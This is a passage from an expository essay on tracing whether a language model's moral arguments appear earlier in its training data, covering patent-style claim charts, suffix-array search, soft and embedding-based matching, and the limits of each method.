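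Readers' interpretations of an author can also influence a model indirectly, through what those readers wrote. A corpus that contains the *Mencius* probably also contains commentaries, lecture notes and student essays about it, some of which compare Mencius with Singer. The post on Love of All Wisdom discusses both ideas. If a model used the child at the well to argue for foreign aid, the source would more likely be a modern comparison than the *Mencius* chapter itself.

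The reply also covers only what the model could learn. Skinner's objection applies in full to historical claims, such as that Mencius had the idea first or that philosophers had already published it.

### Where the comparison with patents fails

A patent applicant has to define the invention in words and is then bound by them. Engelgau first sought a broader claim that did not mention the fixed pivot. The patent office rejected it as an obvious combination of two earlier patents, and later allowed the narrower claim that reached the Supreme Court. Each such limitation makes a patent less valuable, because it covers fewer pedals. Moral ideas have no agreed claim language, and a company that wants its model to look original loses nothing by narrowing one, so it can keep adding qualifications. This is another reason to write the chart before the search. It would also help to ignore any difference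 that never changes what someone should do or why.

Under the USPTO's patent manual, a document that describes one example of a broadly claimed invention anticipates the whole claim. If someone has already described an elastic fastener made of rubber, nobody else can claim all elastic fasteners. This makes sense for patents because it stops one owner from taking something the public already had. In ethics, the same rule would absurdly mean that the first person to tell a child to share a toy had anticipated every general theory of fairness that recommends sharing it. The general principle is often the contribution in a moral idea, so an earlier example should be recorded as an example, and the row for the principle should stay empty.

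Dates can also be a problem. Patent examiners compare everything else with a claim's effective filing date, but a moral idea has no such date, and old texts often can't be dated exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the *Mencius* was probably compiled by Mencius's disciples or their disciples, and that Zhao Qi edited and shortened it in the second century CE. That uncertainty doesn't affect a comparison with Singer, but even a few months can matter when a language model states the idea. Suppose a developer stopped collecting training data in January, a philosopher posted an argument in March, and the model produced the same argument in June. The post shows that the model wasn't the first to state the argument. The model can't have learned it from that post in training, but might have found the post if it could search the web. The searcher therefore has to record both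 when data collection ended and when the model produced its answer.

Finally, ethics has no examiner or court to decide whether two texts state the same idea. In the United States, the patent office must explain why it rejects a claim, and an applicant who disagrees can appeal. Even so, in the pedal case the trial court found the claim obvious, the appeals court reversed that judgment, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court. By then there was no serious dispute about what the earlier patents contained, only about whether a designer would have combined them. Ethics also has no agreed level of ordinary skill. The trial court could define a pedal designer's skill as a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, plus familiarity with pedal controls. It is much less clear whether the corresponding person in ethics is a professor, a nurse or a thoughtful teenager. The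 best available substitute for an official decision is probably to have two people fill in the chart separately and to publish the rows on which they disagree.

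## Searching for the same words

The simplest way to find passages for a claim chart is to guess phrases that an earlier author might have used, such as "refusal of treatment", and search for them. Reading trillions of tokens for every guess would take too long, so search tools sort the corpus once, in advance, and then look up each phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

### How a suffix array finds a phrase

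Computer scientists call the sorted structure a suffix array. Suppose the whole corpus is one nine-word sentence, "the harm we do outweighs the harm we allow". A suffix starts at any word and runs to the end of the corpus, so this corpus has nine suffixes. The longest is the whole sentence and the shortest is "allow". Here are all nine in alphabetical order.

| Row | Suffix | Position of its first word | Word before it |
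|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow | 9 | we |
| 2 | do outweighs the harm we allow | 4 | we |
| 3 | harm we allow | 7 | the |
| 4 | harm we do outweighs the harm we allow | 2 | the |
| 5 | outweighs the harm we allow | 5 | do |
| 6 | the harm we allow | 6 | outweighs |
| 7 | the harm we do outweighs the harm we allow | 1 | (none) |
| 8 | we allow | 8 | harm |
| 9 | we do outweighs the harm we allow | 3 | harm |

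The suffix array is the column of positions: 9, 4, 7, 2, 5, 6, 1, 8, 3. The tool does not store the suffixes themselves, because it can read any of them from the text by starting at its position.

Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other. To find "harm we", we start in the middle of the list, at row 5. Row 5 begins with "outweighs", which comes after "harm" in the alphabet, so any match must be in rows 1 to 4. Row 2 begins with "do", which comes before "harm", so only rows 3 and 4 remain. Both begin with "harm we", so the phrase occurs twice, starting at the seventh word and the second. This method, called binary search, halves the remaining rows with each comparison, so doubling the size of the corpus adds only one step, and searching a trillion positions takes about 40.

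A binary search can also show that a phrase is absent. If we look for "damage we", we move up the list from row 5, up again from row 2, and back down from row 1 ("allow"). There is no row between 1 and 2, so the corpus does not contain the phrase. This proves only that the exact string is absent. Someone looking for earlier comparisons between the damage we do and the damage we merely permit would certainly want this sentence, but a search for "damage we" would miss it.

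### From nine words to trillions

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) builds suffix arrays for four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for a position. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, one machine with 128 processors built the index in about two days, and it takes up 10 terabytes of disk. The tool can count a phrase and locate every occurrence in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The older method stores a count for every short run of tokens. For a corpus of this size, a table of five-token runs would fill 28 terabytes and could not count a six-token phrase.

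Anyone can use the tool over the internet. Its documentation, infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, lists the complete training data of three OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens each, and several general web collections. A searcher can check a phrase against all the training data for these OLMo models in a fraction of a second.

The service also lets users combine phrases with AND and OR, which suits a claim chart because each row can become a group of alternative phrases. For the principle about refusing treatment, one group might contain "refuses treatment" and "declines treatment", and another "impaired judgment" and "not fully autonomous". The search would return passages that contain at least one phrase from each group. By default, the matching phrases must be within 100 tokens of each other, but the user can raise the limit to 1,000.

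Combined searches are not always exhaustive, however. If a group has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram examines a random subset and estimates the total. According to the documentation, this can produce a count of zero for simple combinations such as "birds AND oil", which surely occur together somewhere. A moral query made of common words, say "harm" and "consent", could easily have the same problem. A field in the response shows whether the count is approximate, and searchers should check it before recording an empty result. The tool also matches only whole tokens, so a search for "a" counts the word and not the letter.

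Storage becomes a serious obstacle for collections as large as Common Crawl, the usual substitute when a developer does not release its training data. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44 percent of the size of the text by using an FM-index, a compressed structure that biologists had long used to search genomes.

The last column of the table above shows how the compression works. From top to bottom, it reads "we, we, the, the, do, outweighs", then a gap, then "harm, harm". Sorting the suffixes groups repeated words because the same words tend to come before the same phrases, and a computer can store runs of repeats compactly. The column is also enough to search with, by working backwards through the phrase. A search for "harm we" starts with "we", which begins rows 8 and 9. The word before each of them is "harm". The first "harm" in the last column belongs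 to the first suffix that begins with "harm", and the second to the second, so the search leads to rows 3 and 4, the same rows that binary search found. Adding "the" in front and applying the same rule leads to rows 6 and 7.

Infini-gram mini does this with single bytes instead of words, so it also isn't restricted to whole tokens. It stores only one in 32 of the positions in the suffix array. When it needs one of the others, it steps backwards through the text until it reaches a stored position, then adds the number of steps to that position.

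A small index is slower to search. Xu and colleagues report that counting the occurrences of a short string took up to 0.4 seconds, and that counting those of a thousand-character string took between 8 and 25 seconds in the two corpora for which they give figures. That is still fast enough for someone checking a few hundred phrases. The team indexed 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, in 50 days on one machine, and estimated that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Searching most of the public web for exact wording is therefore practical, though whoever builds the index has to do most of the work.

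### Tracing a whole response

These tools require the searcher to choose the phrases. OLMoTrace takes a model's whole response and finds the matching phrases itself, in five steps.

The tool first finds every span of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer matching span. Each span must stay within one sentence and contain only whole words. A suffix array makes this search quick. For example, if a response contains "harm we cause", which is not in our nine-word corpus, the phrase would fall between rows 3 and 4 of the sorted list. Comparing it with those two rows shows that "harm we" is the longest opening part that occurs in the corpus. The tool therefore needs only one lookup for each starting point in the response.

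Nearly every response contains many such spans, most of them uninteresting. In the second step, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span, which gives a very small product if the span is long or contains rare words. It keeps the spans with the smallest products, up to 5 percent of the number of tokens in the response. Liu and colleagues tested it on 98 conversations in which the average response had 458 tokens. For a response of that length, OLMoTrace would keep up to 23 spans.

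Next, the tool retrieves up to ten passages for each span, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans and merges passages from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents by BM25, a standard formula that scores a document higher the more words it shares with the query, especially rare ones. The query is the user's prompt plus the response.

For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, with 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. The first three steps take 4.46 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues also had a judge model rate how relevant the documents were to the conversation, from 0 to 3. The first document in each list averaged 1.82, and 63 percent of these first documents scored at least 2. A score of 2 meant that the document was on the right topic, though perhaps in a slightly different context, so a document with that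 score can still lack the idea.

The filter in the second step makes OLMoTrace less suitable for moral ideas than for quotations. It is likely to keep philosophers' technical terms because they are rare. But a plain statement that it is worse to hurt someone than to fail to help them consists of very common words, so the filter may discard it even if the corpus contains that exact sentence. OLMoTrace also cannot match a whole argument if the premise is in one sentence and the conclusion in the next, because no span may run past a full stop. Searchers who use OLMoTrace for a first look should then search infini-gram directly for the plainest versions of the idea.

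### Allowing the words to vary

Exact search can miss nearly all relevant passages because of a trivial difference in wording. When Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token collection of educational text, for "olympics gold medalist", they found 838 exact matches. The phrase "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times.

Their own tool, SoftMatcha 2, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets words be swapped, added or dropped. It represents each word by an embedding, so it can measure how close any two words are by their cosine similarity, c. To compare a query with a phrase of the same length, it pairs up the words and calculates

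similarity = 1 − log₁₀₀₀₀ [ 1 + Σ (10000^(1 − c) − 1) ]

where Σ means adding up the term for every pair. An identical pair has c = 1 and adds nothing, so a perfect match scores 1. A poor pair adds a great deal, so the score stays close to that of the worst pair, but the other pairs still count for something. For instance, if "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, then "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62.

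Small differences add up over a longer phrase. If two words each have a similarity of 0.8 to their counterparts, the phrase scores about 0.73, but if ten words do, it scores about 0.57. This scoring is reasonable for finding variants of a fixed expression, but it makes paraphrases harder to find, because a writer who restates an idea changes most of the words.

The tool multiplies the score by a factor below 1 for an added or dropped word. The factor is close to 1 for words that carry little information, such as "the" and "of". But some very short words decide what a moral principle says. "Not", for example, is common enough that the penalty for dropping it is probably mild.

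The number of possible variants grows very quickly with the length of the query, so the tool prunes them as it searches. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists the words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then pairs each of them with words similar to "gold", and adds a third word only to the pairs that occur in the corpus. Pruning loses no matches, because a three-word phrase can't occur in a corpus that doesn't contain its first two words together. Each extra word multiplied the number of lookups by 2.27 on average with pruning, compared with 5.17 without it. As a result, 95 percent of searches of the full 1.4 trillion tokens finished within 0.28 seconds. However, the test queries had at most ten tokens, so a searcher would have to divide a moral principle into several pieces. The index also takes up 21.6 terabytes including the text, and the public English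 demonstration covers a smaller corpus of around 100 billion tokens.

Yoneda and colleagues compare their tool with other kinds of search. The table below gives their assessments of five, including Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine that ranks documents by shared words, and FAISS, a software library for embedding search.

| Tool | Handles trillions of tokens | Finds similar meanings | Respects word order | Exhaustive | Allows added or dropped words |
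|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram and infini-gram mini | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| SoftMatcha (2025) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SoftMatcha 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Elasticsearch | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| FAISS | yes | yes | no | – | – |

They don't say whether FAISS is exhaustive, presumably because embedding search ranks passages by closeness and has no definite set of matches to find. The "yes" for SoftMatcha 2 needs qualifying. The method can find every phrase above a chosen similarity score, but in the experiments it returned only the 20 most similar phrases and ignored any that scored below 0.45. It is also exhaustive only for phrases that its formula counts as similar, and the formula compares single words. Its developers acknowledge that it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would also fail to match "less than fully autonomous" with "wasn't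 in his right mind".

The formula can also rank a phrase with a different meaning above one with the same meaning. In the search for "olympics gold medalist", "olympics silver medalist" scored 84.8 percent, while "olympic gold medallist", which means the same as the query, scored 82.0. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, and silver medals appear in similar contexts to gold ones. The same is likely true of "permissible" and "forbidden". This does little harm if someone reads the results, since a passage that rejects an idea may still state it, but a searcher should not use the score to decide what counts as a match.

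An experiment on benchmark contamination suggests that soft matching adds less than a tenth to what exact matching finds. Yoneda and colleagues checked 2,564 test questions against FineWeb-Edu, dividing each question into ten-token pieces and flagging it if at least 80 percent of the pieces had a match. Exact matching flagged 338 questions. Soft matching flagged 36 more, and the researchers read these and judged 29 to be real cases. In 18 of them the wording differed slightly, for example by a comma, and in the other 11 a problem reappeared with different numbers. Soft matching mostly finds the same sentence with small changes, so the small gain does not mean that reworded versions are rare. Filters that look for shared n-grams fail to remove many semantic duplicates.

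### Scoring originality by overlap

Some researchers use exact search to score the originality of a whole text. The best-known score is the Creativity Index. For each of several minimum lengths, it takes the share of the text's words that are not part of any run of at least that length found in the corpus, then adds up these shares. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual version, which uses minimum lengths from five to twelve words and infini-gram to search the RedPajama corpus. Long runs of words are less likely to recur than short ones, so raising the minimum length never lowers the share of unique words, and nearly any text looks original if the minimum is high enough.

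The choice of lengths therefore matters a good deal. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between two texts could differ by a factor of two depending on whether the lengths were 5 to 7 or 5 to 11. The scores also depend on the corpus. Researchers can therefore learn little about a text from one score alone, and they can compare two scores only if both come from the same settings.

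A more basic criticism is that the index measures wording, not ideas. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested it in three areas, using examples that people considered creative or uncreative, and averaged the shares to give scores from 0 to 1. It worked well in creative writing, where plot summaries by people averaged 0.72 and those by language models 0.53. For research ideas, they compared the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from the AI conference ICLR, after balancing the two groups on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation. Both groups averaged 0.71. Acceptance is only a rough sign that a paper's idea is new, so this result alone would not be decisive.

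Their third test is more informative. It compared conventional solutions to practical problems with unconventional ones that use everyday objects in unusual ways, after the researchers had rephrased both kinds to match in style. The index averaged 0.76 for unconventional solutions and 0.75 for conventional ones, so it barely distinguished between them. There seems little reason to expect it to do better with moral ideas, which people also express in ordinary words.

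In a study by Saakyan and colleagues, professional writers judged most unfamiliar phrases in fiction not to be creative. The more unfamiliar the wording of a phrase from the open OLMo models, the less likely the writers were to say that it fitted its context. Human authors' phrases showed no such pattern. A reader complained that one of the models' phrases, "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", mixed its metaphors. A model's moral claim may therefore get a high originality score simply because it is awkwardly worded.

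Both studies also used a judge model to assess creativity. Saakyan and colleagues found that a judge model's novelty ratings matched expert preferences more closely than an n-gram measure did. But when Lu, Liu and colleagues gave a judge model the same text three times, its verdicts were consistent in only 40 percent of cases. Judge models assess more of what matters than n-gram measures do, but because their verdicts can vary, it is better to run them several times.

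An overlap score can make a familiar moral argument look original when it is reworded, and can make a new principle look derivative when it is written in the stock phrases of medical ethics. The score is best for finding passages that a model may have copied.

### What exact search found in a model's moral reasoning

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about moral text. It mainly studies how models' moral judgments differ between languages, but it also examines whether a model's moral reasoning reproduces its training data or generalises from it. The study used OLMo-2-32B because its training data are open. The first version of the paper traced the model's answers on 75 English scenarios. A later revision traced 26,382 English responses, using infini-gram and the settings of OLMoTrace. The questions came from four collections of moral scenarios,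 some about breaking rules and others about whether an excuse is reasonable.

On average, about 3.1 percent of the text matched the training data verbatim, whether the response gave the right verdict or the wrong one. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model is not reciting memorised judgments and describe what it does as abstraction.

The 3.1 percent may measure the number of matching spans per token rather than the share of the text that matched. The appendix calls the same figure a mean span density, and the researchers capped span density at 0.05 when they ran the search. In OLMoTrace, that cap allows at most five spans for every hundred tokens of the response. If the average of 0.031 also counts spans per token, a typical response had about three matching spans in every hundred tokens. Each span is several tokens long, so the share of the text that matched would be several times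 higher than 3.1 percent.

On either reading, the figure counts only matches that passed the filter, which excludes those made of common words. *Infini-gram* suggests how much a looser test would find. It compared human-written documents with a collection of 360 billion tokens, less than a tenth the size of OLMo-2's training data. For over 90 percent of tokens in the documents, at least the four preceding tokens occurred together somewhere in the collection. Almost any English text can be covered with short matches. The low figure is therefore evidence that OLMo-2 does not reproduce long, distinctive passages when it answers moral questions, but not that 97 percent of the wording was new.

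Low overlap between a model's answer and the corpus can't help us tell whether the model worked out a verdict from general patterns or learned it from a page that used other words. In both cases, the answer would share few long strings with the corpus, even if the page gave the same reason for the verdict.

The scenarios suggest that the ideas were already in the training data. In one, a person stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overwork, and OLMo-2 has to say whether that is a reasonable excuse. Advice columns and workplace manuals must have said thousands of times that exhausted people need rest. Thousands of similarly ordinary judgments had an average overlap of 3.1 percent, so an old idea can have low overlap. The same figure for a surprising moral claim would therefore not be evidence that the claim is original.

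In the first version of the paper, Farid and colleagues made a different argument for abstraction. They used embeddings to compare the model's reasoning with the training passages that OLMoTrace had returned, and most of the cosine similarities were between 0.1 and 0.3. They took this to mean that the model was paraphrasing and combining its sources. However, OLMoTrace had picked those passages because they shared a string with the response, and a page can share a string with an answer while being about something else. The low similarities show that exact search was returning pages that had little to do with the model's reasoning. They are not evidence about pages that stated the same reasoning in other words, because the search could not return those pages.

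In the revision, 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the part of the response where the model thought the problem through, 12 percent were in its explanation, and only about 1 percent were in the final decision. Farid and colleagues count this against the view that the model reproduces memorised decisions. But this is weaker evidence than it first appears. A decision such as "permissible" is a word or two long, and the filter favours long spans, so the decision could hardly have contained many matches even if the model had memorised it.

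Right and wrong answers also overlapped equally with the corpus, which counts against the idea that the model succeeds by copying passages that contain the right answer. But the model may still do better on questions whose answers it has read in other words. Testing this would require searching the corpus for each verdict by meaning, then checking whether accuracy was higher where the search found a match.

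The matches also include text that has no bearing on where the moral ideas came from. Some is repeated from the scenario or instructions in the prompt. Some is formatting, such as "Step 1:" and the labels of required answer fields. A third kind is the vocabulary of ethical theory, including the names of Kant and Rawls, which is most common for questions that explicitly invoke a theory. Anyone tracing a moral response should remove the first two kinds before calculating an overlap.

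The list of most frequently matched pages shows the risk of reading too much into a source. A chapter on ethical decision-making from an online management textbook ranks first, with 10,923 matches. The pages below it include an internet debate about utilitarianism, a pastor's blog, and an essay on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann that appears twice because two websites carry it. The textbook chapter probably ranks first because OLMo-2's responses kept reusing a few stock phrases that also occur in it, not because the model owes much of its morality to the textbook. Farid and colleagues caution that these pages are recurring matches of wording, not evidence that any one site shaped the model's judgments.

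Finally, matching by words favours sources in the language of the response. The ten pages that most often matched English responses are all in English, and the ten for Chinese responses are all wholly or partly in Chinese. Farid and colleagues suggest that the model draws on different parts of its training data in different languages. It may well do so, but the lists would look much the same if it had learned all its moral ideas from English pages and translated them, because a Chinese sentence shares almost no strings with its English equivalent. Most of the pages that matched Arabic responses are mainly in English, but many of these are blogs about Middle Eastern politics, which could contain some Arabic. If an English response repeats an argument that someone made only in Chinese, an exact search for the response's words will almost certainly miss the original.

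## Searching for the same meaning in other words

SoftMatcha 2 compares words one at a time, so it misses an idea when an author has rewritten the whole sentence. Finding the rewritten version requires comparing whole passages by meaning. Usually, an embedding model first selects a shortlist of passages from the corpus, and a judge model then evaluates them.

### How the two stages work

The largest embedding models represent each passage as a list of about 4,096 numbers. Developers train these models on matching pairs of texts, such as a question and its answer, and on mismatched pairs. They adjust the models until matching texts get lists that are closer together than those of mismatched texts.

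To calculate the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, a computer multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0.

The embedding model processes each passage separately from the idea being searched for, so a searcher can embed a corpus once and reuse the result for every later search. But this means the embedding has to summarize a passage before anyone knows what the search will be about. A page on hospital ethics might state the principle about refusing treatment in one sentence and spend the rest on consent forms and staffing, and a single list of numbers has to represent the whole page.

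A judge model reads the idea and the passage together. It can look for a low bar for harm and a high bar for lost benefit, and ignore the staffing. But it has to process every pair from scratch, which takes too much computation for a whole corpus.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues used this method to search for duplicated benchmark problems in Olmo 3's training data. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of the data, which took two days on eight H100 chips. This included all the post-training data, but nearly all of it came from a 1 percent sample of the pretraining data, so embedding everything would take roughly a hundred times as long, or about 200 days on the same chips.

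For each test problem, the researchers took the passages in the top 0.1 percent by cosine similarity and gave a judge model 100 of them from each of five datasets. One version used the closest 100, and another used a random 100. A stronger model then checked the flagged pairs. They found duplicates for 76 percent of the CodeForces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

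The filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters, including those for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4 and Olmo 3. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates, and together they removed 10.9 percent of those in CodeForces and 0.6 percent of those in MBPP. The filters detect shared strings, and few of the duplicates were close copies. In CodeForces, 63 percent of the confirmed pairs had different problem statements but were solved with the same algorithm, and 10 percent were paraphrases in the same language.

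To measure the judge's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge accepted at least 96 percent of the pairs that posed the same task and at most 5.5 percent of the pairs that were not duplicates. It did worse when the training passage posed a broader task that included the test problem, missing 30.4 percent of these pairs for CodeForces and 16.5 percent for MBPP. That weakness would matter in ethics, where the earlier statement is often a general principle and the model's idea is a special case of it.

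Such misses are one reason the 76 percent for CodeForces may be too low. But the first judge's instructions for CodeForces were looser than the paper's own definition of a duplicate. The judge had to decide whether seeing the training problem "could help solve the test problem", and a problem can help without being the same. This pushes the 76 percent up, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

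Cosine similarity was a useful but limited guide to duplication. Fewer than 1 percent of pairs scoring below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. These figures come from programming problems and one embedding model, so a searcher can't assume that a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.6 would work for moral ideas. They also don't show what share of all duplicates lies above a given score. A corpus contains far more passages at 0.4 than at 0.8, so most duplicates could be near 0.4 even if the rate there is low.

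The researchers also trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent. When they instead used the passages closest to the mysteries by cosine similarity, none of which were duplicates, accuracy stayed between 65 and 69 percent. Training on a problem's nearest neighbours in the corpus can therefore do almost nothing to help a model solve it. The reworded mysteries raised accuracy just as much on the half of the benchmark they did not cover, which suggests that the model had learned how such mysteries work rather than particular answers. A model might similarly learn a pattern of moral argument, such as testing a principle on an extreme case, from passages that never mention the idea it later produces.

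### What would duplicate a moral argument

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. The closest equivalent for moral arguments might be to count an earlier passage as a duplicate if anyone who had learned its argument could produce the later one without adding a moral premise. Differences in names, examples and tone would not matter.

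Suppose an old handbook for lawyers advises them to question a confused client's instructions if following the instructions risks any harm to the client or the loss of a great benefit. A reader could turn this into the principle about refusing treatment by replacing the lawyer with a doctor. Whether that replacement adds a moral premise depends on whether doctors and lawyers owe people the same things. Informed readers will disagree about that, whereas programmers can settle the corresponding question about code by running it.

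The definition also depends on who is learning, because a strong reasoner needs less help than a weak one. To hold this constant, the searchers could ask a single model the question that led to the idea, first with no passage, then with the candidate passage, and then with a different passage on the same topic. If the model often produces the idea with the candidate passage but rarely without it, the passage supplies something that the model lacked. The test would need a model that doesn't already produce the idea unaided, probably an older or smaller one.

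A few of the programming pairs were complements, meaning that the training problem required the opposite of what the test problem required, but the same reasoning solved both. Moral arguments can also be complements, as when one author derives a startling conclusion from a principle and accepts the conclusion, while another derives the same conclusion and rejects the principle. Someone who has learned either argument has learned most of the other, so a judge model needs instructions for handling such pairs.

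### The reading load

Suppose a searcher wants to cover a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, within the usual range for open pretraining sets. Splitting it into 500-token passages gives 10 billion passages. If the searcher keeps the top 0.1 percent by cosine similarity, someone still has to judge 10 million.

A person who spent a minute on each of the 10 million passages would need about 83 working years. A judge model could do it much faster. If each passage, together with the idea and the instructions, comes to 700 tokens, the model has to read 7 billion tokens. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost $3,500, plus the cost of the model's output. An AI company could easily afford this, though it would be expensive for a student.

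The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem. It should wrongly accept far fewer than 5.5 percent of the 10 million shortlisted passages, because most would be obviously irrelevant and that figure comes from a sample that deliberately included near misses. But even one error in a thousand would produce 10,000 false matches, and the corpus might contain three real ones. A second judge would remove many of the false matches, though similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

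Spiesberger and colleagues avoided this load by judging no more than 500 passages per problem in each version of the search. They estimate that they compared each problem with about 350 million texts, so the top 0.1 percent would have been about 350,000. Reading only the closest few hundred makes sense when duplicates are common, as with programming exercises. But if one person wrote down a moral idea once, finding it this way depends almost entirely on the embedding model ranking that passage above nearly everything else in the corpus.

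Cutting the text into passages can also split an argument, leaving a premise at the end of one passage and the conclusion at the start of the next. Overlapping the passages by half solves this but doubles their number to 20 billion. The embeddings would also be about four times as large as the corpus, because a list of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, while 500 tokens of English take up about 2.

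### Why embeddings follow the topic

People who ask an embedding model for arguments against a claim often get arguments for it. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested three models with queries that named a claim and asked for arguments supporting or attacking it. For the best model, 39.7 percent of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Deleting a word such as "attacking" from the query changed the similarity scores very little. A standard reranker, a model that reads the query and each result together, reduced this share only to 38.5 percent.

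Special training helped a good deal, bringing wrong-side results down to 2 percent on arguments similar to the training data. But on one set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results that took the right side but on the wrong topic rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent, because the model had begun to match the side at the expense of the topic.

An embedding search may return attacks on an idea along with statements of it, but these are still useful because an attack usually states the idea too. Confusing opposites is a bigger problem when the idea lies in how its parts fit together. A rule with a low bar for harm and a high bar for lost benefit uses the same words as a rule with the bars reversed, so an embedding model may represent the two almost identically.

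Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, explains why training does so little to prevent this. Lo studies models that match images with captions, which often confuse "a red car and a blue dog" with "a blue car and a red dog". Training rewards a model for preferring the right caption to a wrong one, and the wrong one is nearly always about something else. A model can therefore get almost all the reward by checking which words occur and ignoring which colour belongs to which object. Lo proves that the extra reward for getting the pairing right is at most about 0.69 times the share of training comparisons in which the wrong caption uses the same words as the right one. If that share is one in 10,000, the extra reward is at most about 0.00007, while the penalty for guessing between two captions is 0.69 on the same scale. Text embedding models learn from similar comparisons, so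 the explanation probably applies to them too, but Lo did not test it on moral prose or on searches that use one text to find another.

The problem is worse when the passage never names what the searcher is looking for. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) contains five collections of such cases. In one, the query is a mathematics problem, and the right results are problems on other topics that can be solved with the same technique. In another, the query describes an attitude to a war, and the right results are tweets that only imply that attitude. *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) lists how much of the relevant material each search method placed in its top 100 results.

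| Method | Mathematics (3,508 problems) | Tweets (72,122) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini's embedding model | 36% | 23% |
| OBLIQ-IR, an embedding model trained for such queries | 41% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2, reading a pool to which the right results had been added | 79% | 75% |

The last row measures recognition rather than search. GPT-5.2 usually recognized a match when shown one, but the embedding models usually failed to retrieve it. GPT-5 had helped label the correct results, so some of GPT-5.2's success may only reflect its similarity to GPT-5. Still, the gap between recognition and retrieval is wide, and it seems likely to exist for moral ideas too, since people often express a principle only through a story or a verdict.

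Searching a whole corpus is harder than the mathematics test in one way and easier in another. The top 100 of 3,508 problems is nearly 3 percent of the collection, a much larger share than 0.1 percent. But every item in that collection is a mathematics problem, whereas most of a web corpus has nothing to do with ethics. The top 0.1 percent of 10 billion passages might therefore have room for most of what the corpus contains about refusing treatment, for example. It would be much less likely to include a passage that made the same point about a confused client and his lawyer.

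Some of the difficulty may be mathematical. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how long embeddings must be if some query is to return every possible set of k passages from a corpus of n. If d is the number of numbers in each embedding, and every passage in the set must beat every passage outside it by a margin of at least 2γ, then

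d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages. The reason is that each set needs its own query point, these points must be at least 2γ apart, and a space with d dimensions has room for only so many of them. With 10 billion passages and γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 809 numbers for sets of 100, and 7,137 for sets of 1,000, which is more than the largest models use.

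This limit should not worry someone who needs only one earlier statement, because the formula requires just 10 numbers for k = 1. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between topic and argument. It shows that an embedding model can't handle every possible query, but not which queries will fail.

Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is more relevant to a moral search than their theorem. They wrote 50,000 short profiles of people and what they like, and asked questions such as who likes a certain food, each with exactly two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 percent of the right profiles into their top 100 results, while keyword search was almost perfect. The researchers then replaced the items in a smaller set of profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Keyword search's score fell by more than 89 percent, and the score of an embedding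 model called Qwen3 fell by 39 percent. A careful searcher uses both methods because each can find passages that the other misses.

Later work suggests that the length of embeddings rarely limits a search. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the length needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) took collections already embedded by a model and calculated the best possible query point for each question. On nearly all the collections, these points would have found at least 95 percent of the right documents. The models' actual query points rarely found more than half, and often found less than a quarter.

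Models trained on example questions can still miss most of the right documents for new ones. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions whose answers require reasoning, two models found over 95 percent of the right documents for questions they had trained on, but only 15 and 25 percent for new questions. A search for a seemingly new moral idea is bound to be a new question, so a trained model could miss most earlier statements of the idea too.

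### Better queries and better descriptions

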